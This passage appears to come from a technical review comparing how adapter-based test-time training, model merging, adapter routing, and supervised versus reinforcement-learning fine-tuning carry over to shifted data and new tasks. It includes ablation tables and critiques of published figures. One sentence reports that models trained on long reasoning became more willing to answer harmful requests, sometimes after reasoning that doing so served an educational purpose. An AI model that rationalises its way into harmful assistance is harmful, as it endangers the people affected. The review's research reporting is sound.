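SyCo's test-time loss combines the paraphrase term and the labelled source examples described earlier with a self-training term, which uses the model's most confident answer as a label while discouraging overconfidence. The full method scores 85.37 on unseen data and 78.01 on unseen tasks. The table lists how many points each score drops when Zhang and colleagues change one part of SyCo.

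| Change to SyCo | Points lost, unseen data | Points lost, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Let every component change | 2.62 | 3.64 |
| Open a random 10% of components | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| Open the components with the largest coefficients | 1.77 | 3.15 |
| Choose components by IPC score | −0.28 | 0.71 |
| Use a fixed learning rate | 1.43 | 1.89 |
| Remove the paraphrase term | 1.02 | 2.06 |
| Remove the self-training term | 0.81 | 3.54 |
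| Remove the labelled source examples | 1.46 | 1.15 |
| Replace the whole loss with entropy minimisation | 0.60 | 4.04 |

The IPC result is the only rank reversal in the table. IPC is an importance score that combines the estimated sensitivity of the loss to each parameter with the uncertainty of that estimate. Zhang and colleagues used it to protect the parameters that matter most to the source tasks, while keeping the same share of components trainable. It scored 85.65 on unseen data and 77.30 on unseen tasks. As the hypothesis predicts, protecting these parameters helped on shifted data from the source tasks and hurt on new tasks. But neither difference reaches the rough noise thresholds used above for SyCo's other results, about 0.8 points on unseen data and 1.3 on unseen tasks.

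If the hypothesis is right, removing the labelled source examples should also lower performance more on unseen data. It did, but the two drops differ by only 0.31 points. If the noise on the two tests is independent, the difference would have to exceed about 1.5 points to be convincing.

Only two rows pass that threshold, and both concern the loss function. Entropy minimisation did almost as well as SyCo's full loss on perturbed source inputs but lost 4 points on new tasks. Removing the self-training term had a similar effect. This fits the idea that new tasks depend more on what the model learns during the test. However, these experiments varied what guided the updates and not how much of the adapter could change, so they don't show that new tasks need a larger change to the weights.

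The rows also can't be added up as separate contributions. On unseen data, entropy minimisation scored 84.77, higher than SyCo's loss with any one of its three terms removed. Without the source examples, the other two terms scored 83.91. The source examples may therefore be partly offsetting harm that the other terms cause on familiar tasks, rather than adding useful information.

Letting every component change hurt performance more on unseen tasks than on unseen data, and so did letting the largest components change. These results go against the simple version of the hypothesis, that unseen tasks just need more freedom. Zhang and colleagues also tested SyCo on four base models without TA-LoRA, which it uses to learn from several sources. Removing TA-LoRA lowered scores by 2.5 to 3.1 points on unseen data and by 3.4 to 4.7 points on unseen tasks, though one of the four pairs of results may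 be mislabelled, as noted earlier. This suggests that a good source solution matters at least as much for unseen tasks as for unseen data.

A more direct test would vary the share of components that SyCo opens, from none to all, and plot both scores. If the hypothesis is right, the score on unseen tasks will peak at a larger share than the other score. Zhang and colleagues compared only selection rules that opened 10% of components, so their results can't be used to test this.

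### Merging adapted models

Merging combines several adapted models into one without training on all their data together. The simplest method averages each weight across the models. Task arithmetic, a slightly more general method, first subtracts the base weights $\theta_0$ from each adapted model $\theta_i$ and then adds up the differences:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\theta_i-\theta_0).$$

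With $\lambda=1/M$, this is the plain average. A larger $\lambda$ keeps more of what each source model learned, including the parts that conflict. If one model raised a weight by 4 and another lowered it by 3, the changes sum to 1, which suits neither model. TIES reduces such conflicts by discarding small changes, choosing the sign with the larger total for each weight, and combining only the changes with that sign.

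LoRA adapters need extra care because each update is a product. Averaging the factors of two adapters separately gives

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2}=\frac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1\right).$$

The last two terms pair one adapter's input features with the other's outputs, a pairing neither adapter learned. Averaging the products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ avoids these terms.

Merging models might combine abilities they learned separately. In *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) compared how well eight merging methods do this. For language, they fine-tuned a multilingual model on five tasks, each in a different language, including question answering in English and summarisation in Thai. They then merged the five models and tested the merged model on both the original task-language pairs and new ones. For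 images, they merged 24 classifiers, each trained on one category of object in one visual style, and tested the merged model on the same categories in the other styles. In both cases, the new combinations involve familiar tasks on shifted data rather than new tasks.

| Model | Images, original pairs | Images, new pairs | Language, original pairs | Language, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.8 | 59.4 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
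| Joint multi-task training | 78.6 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 18.8 |
| Plain averaging | 63.2 | 60.7 | 41.4 | 16.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.8 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 18.1 |
| Fisher merging | 63.5 | 60.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 |
| RegMean | 66.2 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 15.6 |
| MaTS | 66.4 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 15.8 |

In Fisher merging, each model has more influence over the weights its predictions are more sensitive to. RegMean chooses each merged layer so that its outputs stay close to those of the original models' layers, and MaTS solves a related but more complex problem.

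On images, every merging method in the table improved on the base model for both the original and the new pairs, and the methods that were best on the original pairs were also best on the new ones. Joint training did far better on the original pairs but did worse than the base model on the new ones.

In the language experiments, Tam and colleagues found the opposite relation. Methods that scored higher on the original task-language pairs tended to score lower on new pairs. The correlation across all eight methods is about −0.88, but it shrinks to −0.36 without Fisher merging, which barely improved on the base model for the original pairs. The evidence for a general trade-off is therefore weak. The evidence is stronger that most of the merged models did worse than the base model on new pairs. Reuse was harmful here, although the hypothesis predicts that it should help with familiar tasks on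 shifted data. Each source model was trained on its task in only one language, so the updates may have tied the task to that language.

The results for TIES are hard to interpret because Tam and colleagues list a score of 17.5 on new language pairs in one table and scores between 20.0 and 26.1 in another. In the second table, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.0 improved the score on the original pairs from 47.0 to 50.0 but lowered the score on the new pairs from 26.1 to 20.0. Tam and colleagues suggest that tuning settings on the original tasks is generally safe, but here it would have selected the worst setting for the new pairs.

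As MaTS merged more image classifiers, its average score also fell on the original pairs, from 74.7 with two models to 66.4 with all 24, but rose on new pairs, from 52.4 to 61.5. Each extra model interferes with the others but also adds variety, and both effects levelled off after about ten models.

Merging can also raise scores on source tasks while lowering them on new ones. In *LiST*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) merged adapters for LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, and tested the merged models on eight source tasks and four new ones. The base model averaged 42.6 on the source tasks and 45.5 on the new tasks. All seven merging methods raised the source-task average, but six lowered the new-task average, to between 43.8 and 44.6. Those six lost 9 to 12 points on a visual question-answering dataset and gained 9 to 11 on mathematics problems about tables, so a different choice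 of four new tasks could easily have made merging look beneficial.

Some merging methods do better than others on both scores. *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression* (Lee, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) presents a method based on LoRA's matrix $A$, which reduces a long input vector to a few numbers and so ignores part of the input. Lee and colleagues noticed that this ignored part shrinks during training and that models tend to perform better when it is small. Their method chooses a weight for each adapter to minimise the ignored part on unlabelled examples.

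One study merged adapters for ten vision tasks and tested the result on those ten and on ten others. As a percentage of the score of a model fine-tuned on each task, its merging method averaged 95.1% on the source tasks and 87.1% on the others, compared with 82.4% and 76.8% for task arithmetic. Both improvements are large, but nine of the ten "unseen" tasks closely resemble a source task. For example, each set includes a different measure of depth. In this report's terms, the result is therefore mainly about new datasets.

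The comparison with the strongest competitor, RobustMerge, is less certain. It averaged 93.8 and 86.0, but its scores on the 20 tasks match those from an earlier experiment that merged all 20 adapters, except for a 0.1 difference on one task. Either the choice of adapters hardly affected RobustMerge, or these scores come from the earlier experiment, in which case none of the tasks was unseen.

### Routing each input to adapters

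A merged model uses the same weights for every input. A router instead keeps the adapters separate and decides which to use for each input, so an adapter that is useless for one request can still serve another. In Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HiLoRA*, the router needs no training of its own. It takes 20 examples from each adapter's training data, converts them to vectors with an embedding model, and fits a normal distribution to them. For a new input with vector $z$, the score of adapter $i$ is

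$$s_i=\frac{1}{d}\log p_i(z),$$

where $p_i$ is the density fitted for that adapter and $d$ is the length of the vector. If any scores are positive, the router keeps only those adapters. Otherwise it keeps at least the three with the highest scores, and more if even the best score is very low. It then selects individual LoRA components from these adapters for each token.

(The formula is incomplete as a recipe. Twenty examples can't determine a full covariance matrix for vectors with hundreds of entries, so a working version has to simplify or regularise it.)

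A router that chooses among known tasks can fail on a new one because it has no option for "none of these". Many routers turn scores into shares with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −2 and −5 give shares of 95% and 5%, and so do scores of −20 and −23, even though the lower scores mean that the input is far from both tasks. HiLoRA first uses the value of the best score to decide how many adapters to include, then uses softmax to divide components among them. It usually activated one or two adapters for source tasks, and up to 11 for new task types.

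The closest source may not be useful, even if the router finds it. When the booking site asks which language a hotel review is in, the review closely resembles the sentiment adapter's training examples, so the router will choose that adapter unless the embedding gives enough weight to the question. The model may then answer "positive". Han and colleagues prove bounds on how often their router misses the source whose inputs are distributed most like the new ones, but the bounds do not guarantee that this source's adapter helps.

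One test of HiLoRA used ten natural language inference tasks, and adapters were available for five of them, the source tasks. Using LLaMA 2 with 7 billion weights, HiLoRA averaged 63.4 over all ten, close to the 65.1 from giving every task its own adapter. This average includes both source tasks and new datasets, so good scores on the source tasks could offset poor scores on the new datasets. On two of the source tasks, HiLoRA scored slightly higher than the task's own adapter, which suggests that it also drew on the other adapters.

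A second experiment removed all ten inference adapters and left those for other types of task.

| Method, ten inference tasks | Adapters for five of the ten | No inference adapters |
|---|---|---|
| HiLoRA | 63.4 | 46.5 |
| Average of all adapters' outputs | 55.4 | 43.6 |
| All adapters merged into one | 41.6 | 11.7 |

HiLoRA's lead over simply averaging the adapters' outputs fell from 8.1 points in the first experiment to 3.0 in the second. More adapters were also available in the second experiment, so novelty may not be the only cause. But when Han and colleagues held out each of ten task types in turn, the lead averaged only 2.0 points. Careful routing apparently helped much more when some adapters matched the type of task.

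The HiLoRA abstract reports gains of up to 55% over other methods, but that figure seems to come from comparing HiLoRA's 61.6 on coreference tasks with the merged adapter's 7.0. The merged adapter scored about 1% on one three-way inference dataset, far below chance, so its answers were probably in an unusable form. Averaging the adapters' outputs scored 60.7 on coreference, 0.9 points below HiLoRA.

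Han and colleagues also tested HiLoRA with FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on many tasks of this kind, including inference. Without inference adapters, HiLoRA's average fell by 4.2 points with this model, instead of 16.9. This smaller drop is not evidence that routing works better on new task types, because inference was not new to the base model.

LiST searches for a new mixture of adapters for each input. It starts with a mixture of adapters for similar tasks, then looks for weights that make the model's predictions less uncertain, with penalties for moving too far from the starting mixture. If the search finds no clear improvement, LiST uses the starting mixture. With LLaVA, it averaged 73.5 on source tasks and 56.2 on new ones, well above the base model on both.

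On source tasks, though, the comparison with merging is unequal. LiST uses each input's task label to give that task's own adapter a fixed share of the starting mixture, while a merged model uses one set of weights for all eight tasks. Using each task's own adapter alone gives 73.4, so the search added almost nothing on these tasks. New tasks have no matching adapter, so LiST's lead over the merged models there is better evidence that choosing a mixture for each input helps.

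To find out why a router does badly on a new task, an evaluator can run every source adapter separately on a labelled sample of that task. If one adapter does much better than the router, the router made a poor choice. If none of them beats the base model, choosing a different single adapter wouldn't have helped, and improving the result requires either combining adapters or training further on the target task.

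## Applying the two tests to reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Studies of these models and of agents often report "out-of-domain" scores, but that label can mean any of three levels of novelty. The table sorts the changes that these studies make between training and test. (Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back.)

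| Change | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| harder problems | Sokoban with two boxes instead of one | shifted data |
| different images | red playing cards instead of black ones | shifted data |
| changed rule | a jack counts as 11 instead of 10 | new dataset |
| another subject | programming after training on mathematics | new task type |
| another environment | a web shop after training on household chores | new task type |

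Rewording a problem without changing its answer also produces shifted data. Changing a rule alters both the instruction and the correct answers, but not the type of task.

Much of the debate compares supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies the right answers, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. One common version, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and gives an answer with reward $r_i$ the weight

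$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, each right answer has a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.58. The models in the studies below date from 2024 and 2025, and most have between 8 and 20 billion parameters.

### Changed rules and changed images

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In a card game, the model combines four card values into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows directions through a city, using "north" or "east" in training and "left" or "right" in the test. Other tests keep the rules but change the images, from black suits to red or from New York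 to other cities.

Chu and colleagues first gave every model supervised training, then continued with either more supervised training or reinforcement learning. They used equal computation for both in the changed-rule comparisons.

| Test | Level | Start | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | new dataset | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | new dataset | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
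| Navigation by text, new directions | new dataset | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation by images, new directions | new dataset | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, red suits | shifted data | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation by images, other cities | shifted data | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised all six scores and more supervised training lowered all six, but the size of the effects varied a lot. On new card values, reinforcement learning added only 3 to 3.5 points. The three scores for other cities are all multiples of one eighteenth, as they would be if the test had 18 routes. If so, supervised training lowered the score by one route and reinforcement learning raised it by eleven.

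The reinforcement-learning setup also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. On the text version of the card game, the gain on new values was 0.48 points with one checking step and 5.99 with ten, so the advantage on changed rules depended partly on repeated checking.

Reinforcement learning also needed the supervised stage. Without it, the Llama model wrote rambling answers that the program couldn't extract a result from, and every run failed. But when Chu and colleagues started from a checkpoint with too much supervised training, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance on the changed rule. Their experiment therefore compares two ways of continuing training after a supervised start.

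### From mathematics to other tasks

Training on one subject and testing on others is a larger change. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The supervised version learned from correct worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The reinforcement-learning version used GRPO and was rewarded only for correct final answers.

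The mathematics tests below use new examples or new datasets, and the other tests use new task types. Each figure is an average recomputed from the individual scores.

| Tests | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (four tests) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
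| Tasks that need little reasoning (four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score in every group of tasks. (The paper gives the reinforcement learning model's average for other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.) Supervised training improved mathematics scores almost as much but lowered scores on tasks that need little reasoning. Its apparent gain on other reasoning comes almost entirely from ACPBench, a test of planning, where the base model scored 10.7 and the supervised model 68.6. On programming, the supervised model fell from 29.7 to 21.9, while the reinforcement learning model rose to 40.6.

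Some of the supervised model's losses look like problems with the answer format. Its score on HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgments about whether a text contains invented information, fell from 35.7 to 2.3, far below what guessing would give. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions by Qwen3-32B, and their model scored 75.2 on HaluEval after one pass through their data. They measured 54.7 for the base model, rather than 35.7, so the two teams evidently prompted or scored the models differently. The score of 2.3 is therefore poor evidence that the supervised model lost the ability to make these judgments.

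To compare models, Huan and colleagues use a transferability index,

$$\mathrm{TI}=100\times\frac{\text{mean relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{mean relative gain on mathematics}}.$$

The index can mislead because a relative gain is huge when the base score is small, so differences in points are a safer guide. ACPBench alone contributes a gain of over 500% for both methods. The published index for other reasoning is 68.6 for supervised training and 79.6 for reinforcement learning, but applying the formula to the published scores gives about 86 and 84, which reverses the order. A second supervised model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, gets 741.5 because it improved so little in mathematics that the denominator is close to zero.

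Huan and colleagues also evaluated more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning transferred better. These models differ in their data and base models too, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning stays closer to the base model because it trains on the model's own answers. Huan and colleagues measured the shift in next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On an instruction-following test, the divergence was 0.283 for the supervised model without long reasoning and 0.019 for the reinforcement-learning model. When asked for a resignation email, a supervised model used many words typical of its mathematics solutions, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

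### Component skills

An average score can hide which parts of reasoning improved. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests five skills separately: calculation, listing all cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. It covers mathematics, science, programming and tasks that need little reasoning, with 50 to 200 questions for each combination of skill and subject. For a model trained on mathematics, the mathematics questions mostly come from new datasets, while the other subjects are new task types.

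Reinforcement learning gave more even results across the five skills than supervised training did. In mathematics, a supervised model with 4 billion parameters scored about three times as high as its base model at finding errors but fell below it at listing cases and simulation. The 14-billion-parameter supervised model fell below its base model on calculation, simulation and recall. On tasks that need little reasoning, neither method transferred strongly, though reinforcement learning lowered performance less. These results don't independently confirm those of Huan and colleagues, because both studies used the same 14-billion-parameter models.

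Bai and colleagues argue that the training objective explains the difference, since both methods changed about 98% of the weights by similar amounts. That similarity is surprising. By their listed settings, both methods ran for about 140 steps, but supervised training had a learning rate 50 times as high, so it should have moved the weights much further. The share of normalisation weights that changed is also exactly 55.23% for all three trained models. Perhaps they measured the changes from a different model than the one where training began, in which case the difference between those two models would account for most of the measured change.

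### Training length, data and prompts

Several later studies attribute the weakness of supervised training to how researchers carried it out. The supervised model in the mathematics experiment made only 1.5 passes through its training data, according to the settings in Bai and colleagues' paper. Ren and colleagues reproduced its weak transfer with one pass, but most of their scores recovered by the eighth pass.

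Repetition seems to matter as well as the number of steps. With the same batch size and number of steps, eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave better results than one pass through 20,000. The scores were 61.7 versus 48.0 on a competition-mathematics test and 63.4 versus 59.8 on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

Ren and colleagues also varied the training data for the same 14-billion-parameter base model.

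| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions, final summary only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

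Training on long mathematical reasoning raised every score in the table. Training on NuminaMath, a set of lower-quality solutions, lowered every score, including mathematics, so specialisation can't fully explain the harm. The arithmetic game improved all three kinds of reasoning but slightly worsened instruction following.

The second and third rows contain a rank reversal. Training on long reasoning gives a higher mathematics score but a lower instruction-following score than training on the final summaries. The same reversal appeared with two other base models, where long reasoning led by 12.7 and 22.4 points on MATH500 but trailed by 7.1 and 5.7 on IFEval. This agreement makes the reversal more convincing than any of the small ones in the SyCo results.

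Longer training also has drawbacks. The models trained on long reasoning became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer would serve an educational purpose. A very aggressive schedule eventually lowered scores on mathematics and other tasks. Ren and colleagues did not train a reinforcement-learning model for comparison, so their results show that supervised training can transfer, but not that it transfers as well as reinforcement learning.

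Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked at prompts instead. They reproduced the failure on changed rules in the card game and in Sokoban. In Sokoban, they renamed the four moves, for example from "up" to "1", and supervised models' scores usually fell to near zero.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues gave the model the new names but used a scoring program that accepted only the old ones. In Sokoban, the model then succeeded about as often as it had on the training prompts. It could still solve the puzzle but kept using the old names despite the changed instruction. Its training prompt had never varied, which was also true of the harm classifier that kept answering its old question.

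Lin and colleagues then named the moves with four random words in each training example and stated their meanings in the prompt. This greatly improved results on unseen names without much change on the original task. It also made the test less novel, because the model had now been trained to read new names. Varied training made the card game test less novel too, since one of the training rules made a jack worth 7 and one of the tests made all three face cards worth 7.

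Varied prompts didn't prepare the models for harder problems, such as larger Sokoban grids or five cards instead of four. For these, Lin and colleagues added worked reasoning to the training answers. They report that supervised training with both varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the worked reasoning came from a model they had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Supervised training can evidently pass on what that model learned, but the experiment doesn't show that supervised training could have reached the same level without that model.

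*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on data. It proposes filtering the supervised training data so that SFT generalizes as well as RL in models that take images and text.

### From logic puzzles to ordinary language

In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the training data contain almost no knowledge of the world. The model must find values that make a logical formula true in deduction problems, the next number in a sequence in induction problems, and the assumptions that would make a given conclusion true in abduction problems. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion weights on worked solutions by larger models. They then tested the trained models on the kinds of puzzle left out of their training and on five datasets in ordinary language, including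 detective stories and claims from Twitter. All of these are new task types by the definitions used here.

The table gives four of the 64 trained models, all with solutions by the larger Qwen model.

| Model and training | Trained puzzle, before and after | Ordinary-language average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, deduction, added experts | 79.7 → 92.0 | 68.4 → 71.0 |
| Llama, abduction, full fine-tuning | 1.7 → 39.7 | 55.4 → 59.2 |
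| Llama, deduction, added layers | 14.0 → 70.0 | 55.4 → 52.0 |
| Qwen3, abduction, added layers | 35.3 → 35.7 | 68.4 → 55.3 |

Both scores rose in the first two rows. In the third row, the model gained 56 points on the trained puzzle but got worse elsewhere. In the last, the model learned almost nothing and got much worse at the other tasks. Overall, only 30 of the 64 models beat their untrained version's average on the ordinary-language datasets.

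The abstract's gain of "up to 14.60" comes from one model on one dataset, WinoWhy, where the score rose from 48.6 to 63.2. The largest gain in the five-dataset average was 3.8 points. Cao and colleagues also conclude that deduction transfers best, based on the best models for each kind of training. The full results don't support this conclusion, because the ordinary-language score, averaged over all 16 models for each kind of training, fell most after deduction. It fell by 1.9 points after deduction, 1.5 after abduction, 1.4 after induction and 0.8 after a mixture of the three.

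The training method mattered more for Qwen3. Seven of the eight models with added experts beat the untrained version, compared with two of the other 24. Adding experts involves copying part of some layers, training only the new parameters, and using a router to choose between the copy and the original. Keeping the original parameters may have protected the model's existing abilities, but adding whole new layers also kept the original parameters and often gave poor results.

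### From one environment to another

Reinforcement learning doesn't always protect other abilities either. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights in one environment at a time and tested them in the others. The four environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping), SciWorld (laboratory experiments) and Sokoban. Each run lasted 150 steps of GRPO. They averaged the last four checkpoints and repeated every experiment with three seeds.

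The base model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it needed initial training, which produced two starting models. The first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second had supervised training on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates for the second starting model.

| Trained in | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
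|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | n/a | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | n/a | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | 17.0 | n/a | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | n/a | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | n/a |

Every agent improved in its own environment and got worse in the other three. With the first starting model, four of six scores in other environments fell, and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less.

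However, most of these 18 scores don't measure performance on new task types. Both starting models had already been trained on WebShop, and the second had also been trained on ALFWorld and SciWorld, so scores in those environments measure how much the agent forgot about an earlier source task. Only seven scores come from environments absent from all this training, and five of them fell.

The supervised preparation seems to have reduced forgetting. WebShop success fell from 34.4 to 15.0 after the first starting model was trained in Sokoban, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 after the second was. But the second starting model lost more than the first on Sokoban, which the preparation did not include.

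Liu and colleagues looked for features of the training environment that predicted smaller losses. Training on SciWorld produced the smallest losses, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. They suggest that the amount of information the agent sees at each step and the difficulty of planning explain this order.

| Environment | Characters per observation | Mean number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
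| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The two better training environments have high values in both columns. An abstract puzzle did better than simulated housework, so realism didn't help. But four environments are too few to separate the effects of these two features from those of other differences between the environments. The number of steps is also an odd measure of planning, because every failed attempt counts as 50 steps. Ranking the environments by number of steps gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by the starting model's success rate, so the measure may mainly reflect how often the agent failed.

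The amount learned in the training environment could also have explained the ranking. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the Sokoban agent longer, until it had gained 68.4 points in Sokoban, more than the ALFWorld agent had gained in ALFWorld. Sokoban still ranked ahead of ALFWorld and WebShop.

They also tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations, such as the colour of a wall. Success in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one, with a mean gain of 2.8 points. Gains in the training environment changed little. This is better evidence than the ranking, although the extra text may have helped by teaching the agent to ignore distractions. The agent did better than the starting model in only one of the 15 cases, so the technique mostly reduced losses.

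When Liu and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning, the second starting model learned Sokoban much better but did worse everywhere else.

| Agent trained in Sokoban | Sokoban | ALFWorld | WebShop | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 49.8 | 20.0 | 34.0 | 13.0 |
| Without reasoning | 74.8 | 9.2 | 25.8 | 7.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning keeps an agent from relying on shortcuts that work only in the training environment. But they turned reasoning off during both training and testing, and an agent that can't reason might do worse in the other environments even before any training in Sokoban. Testing the starting model without reasoning in those environments would show how much of the loss came from training.
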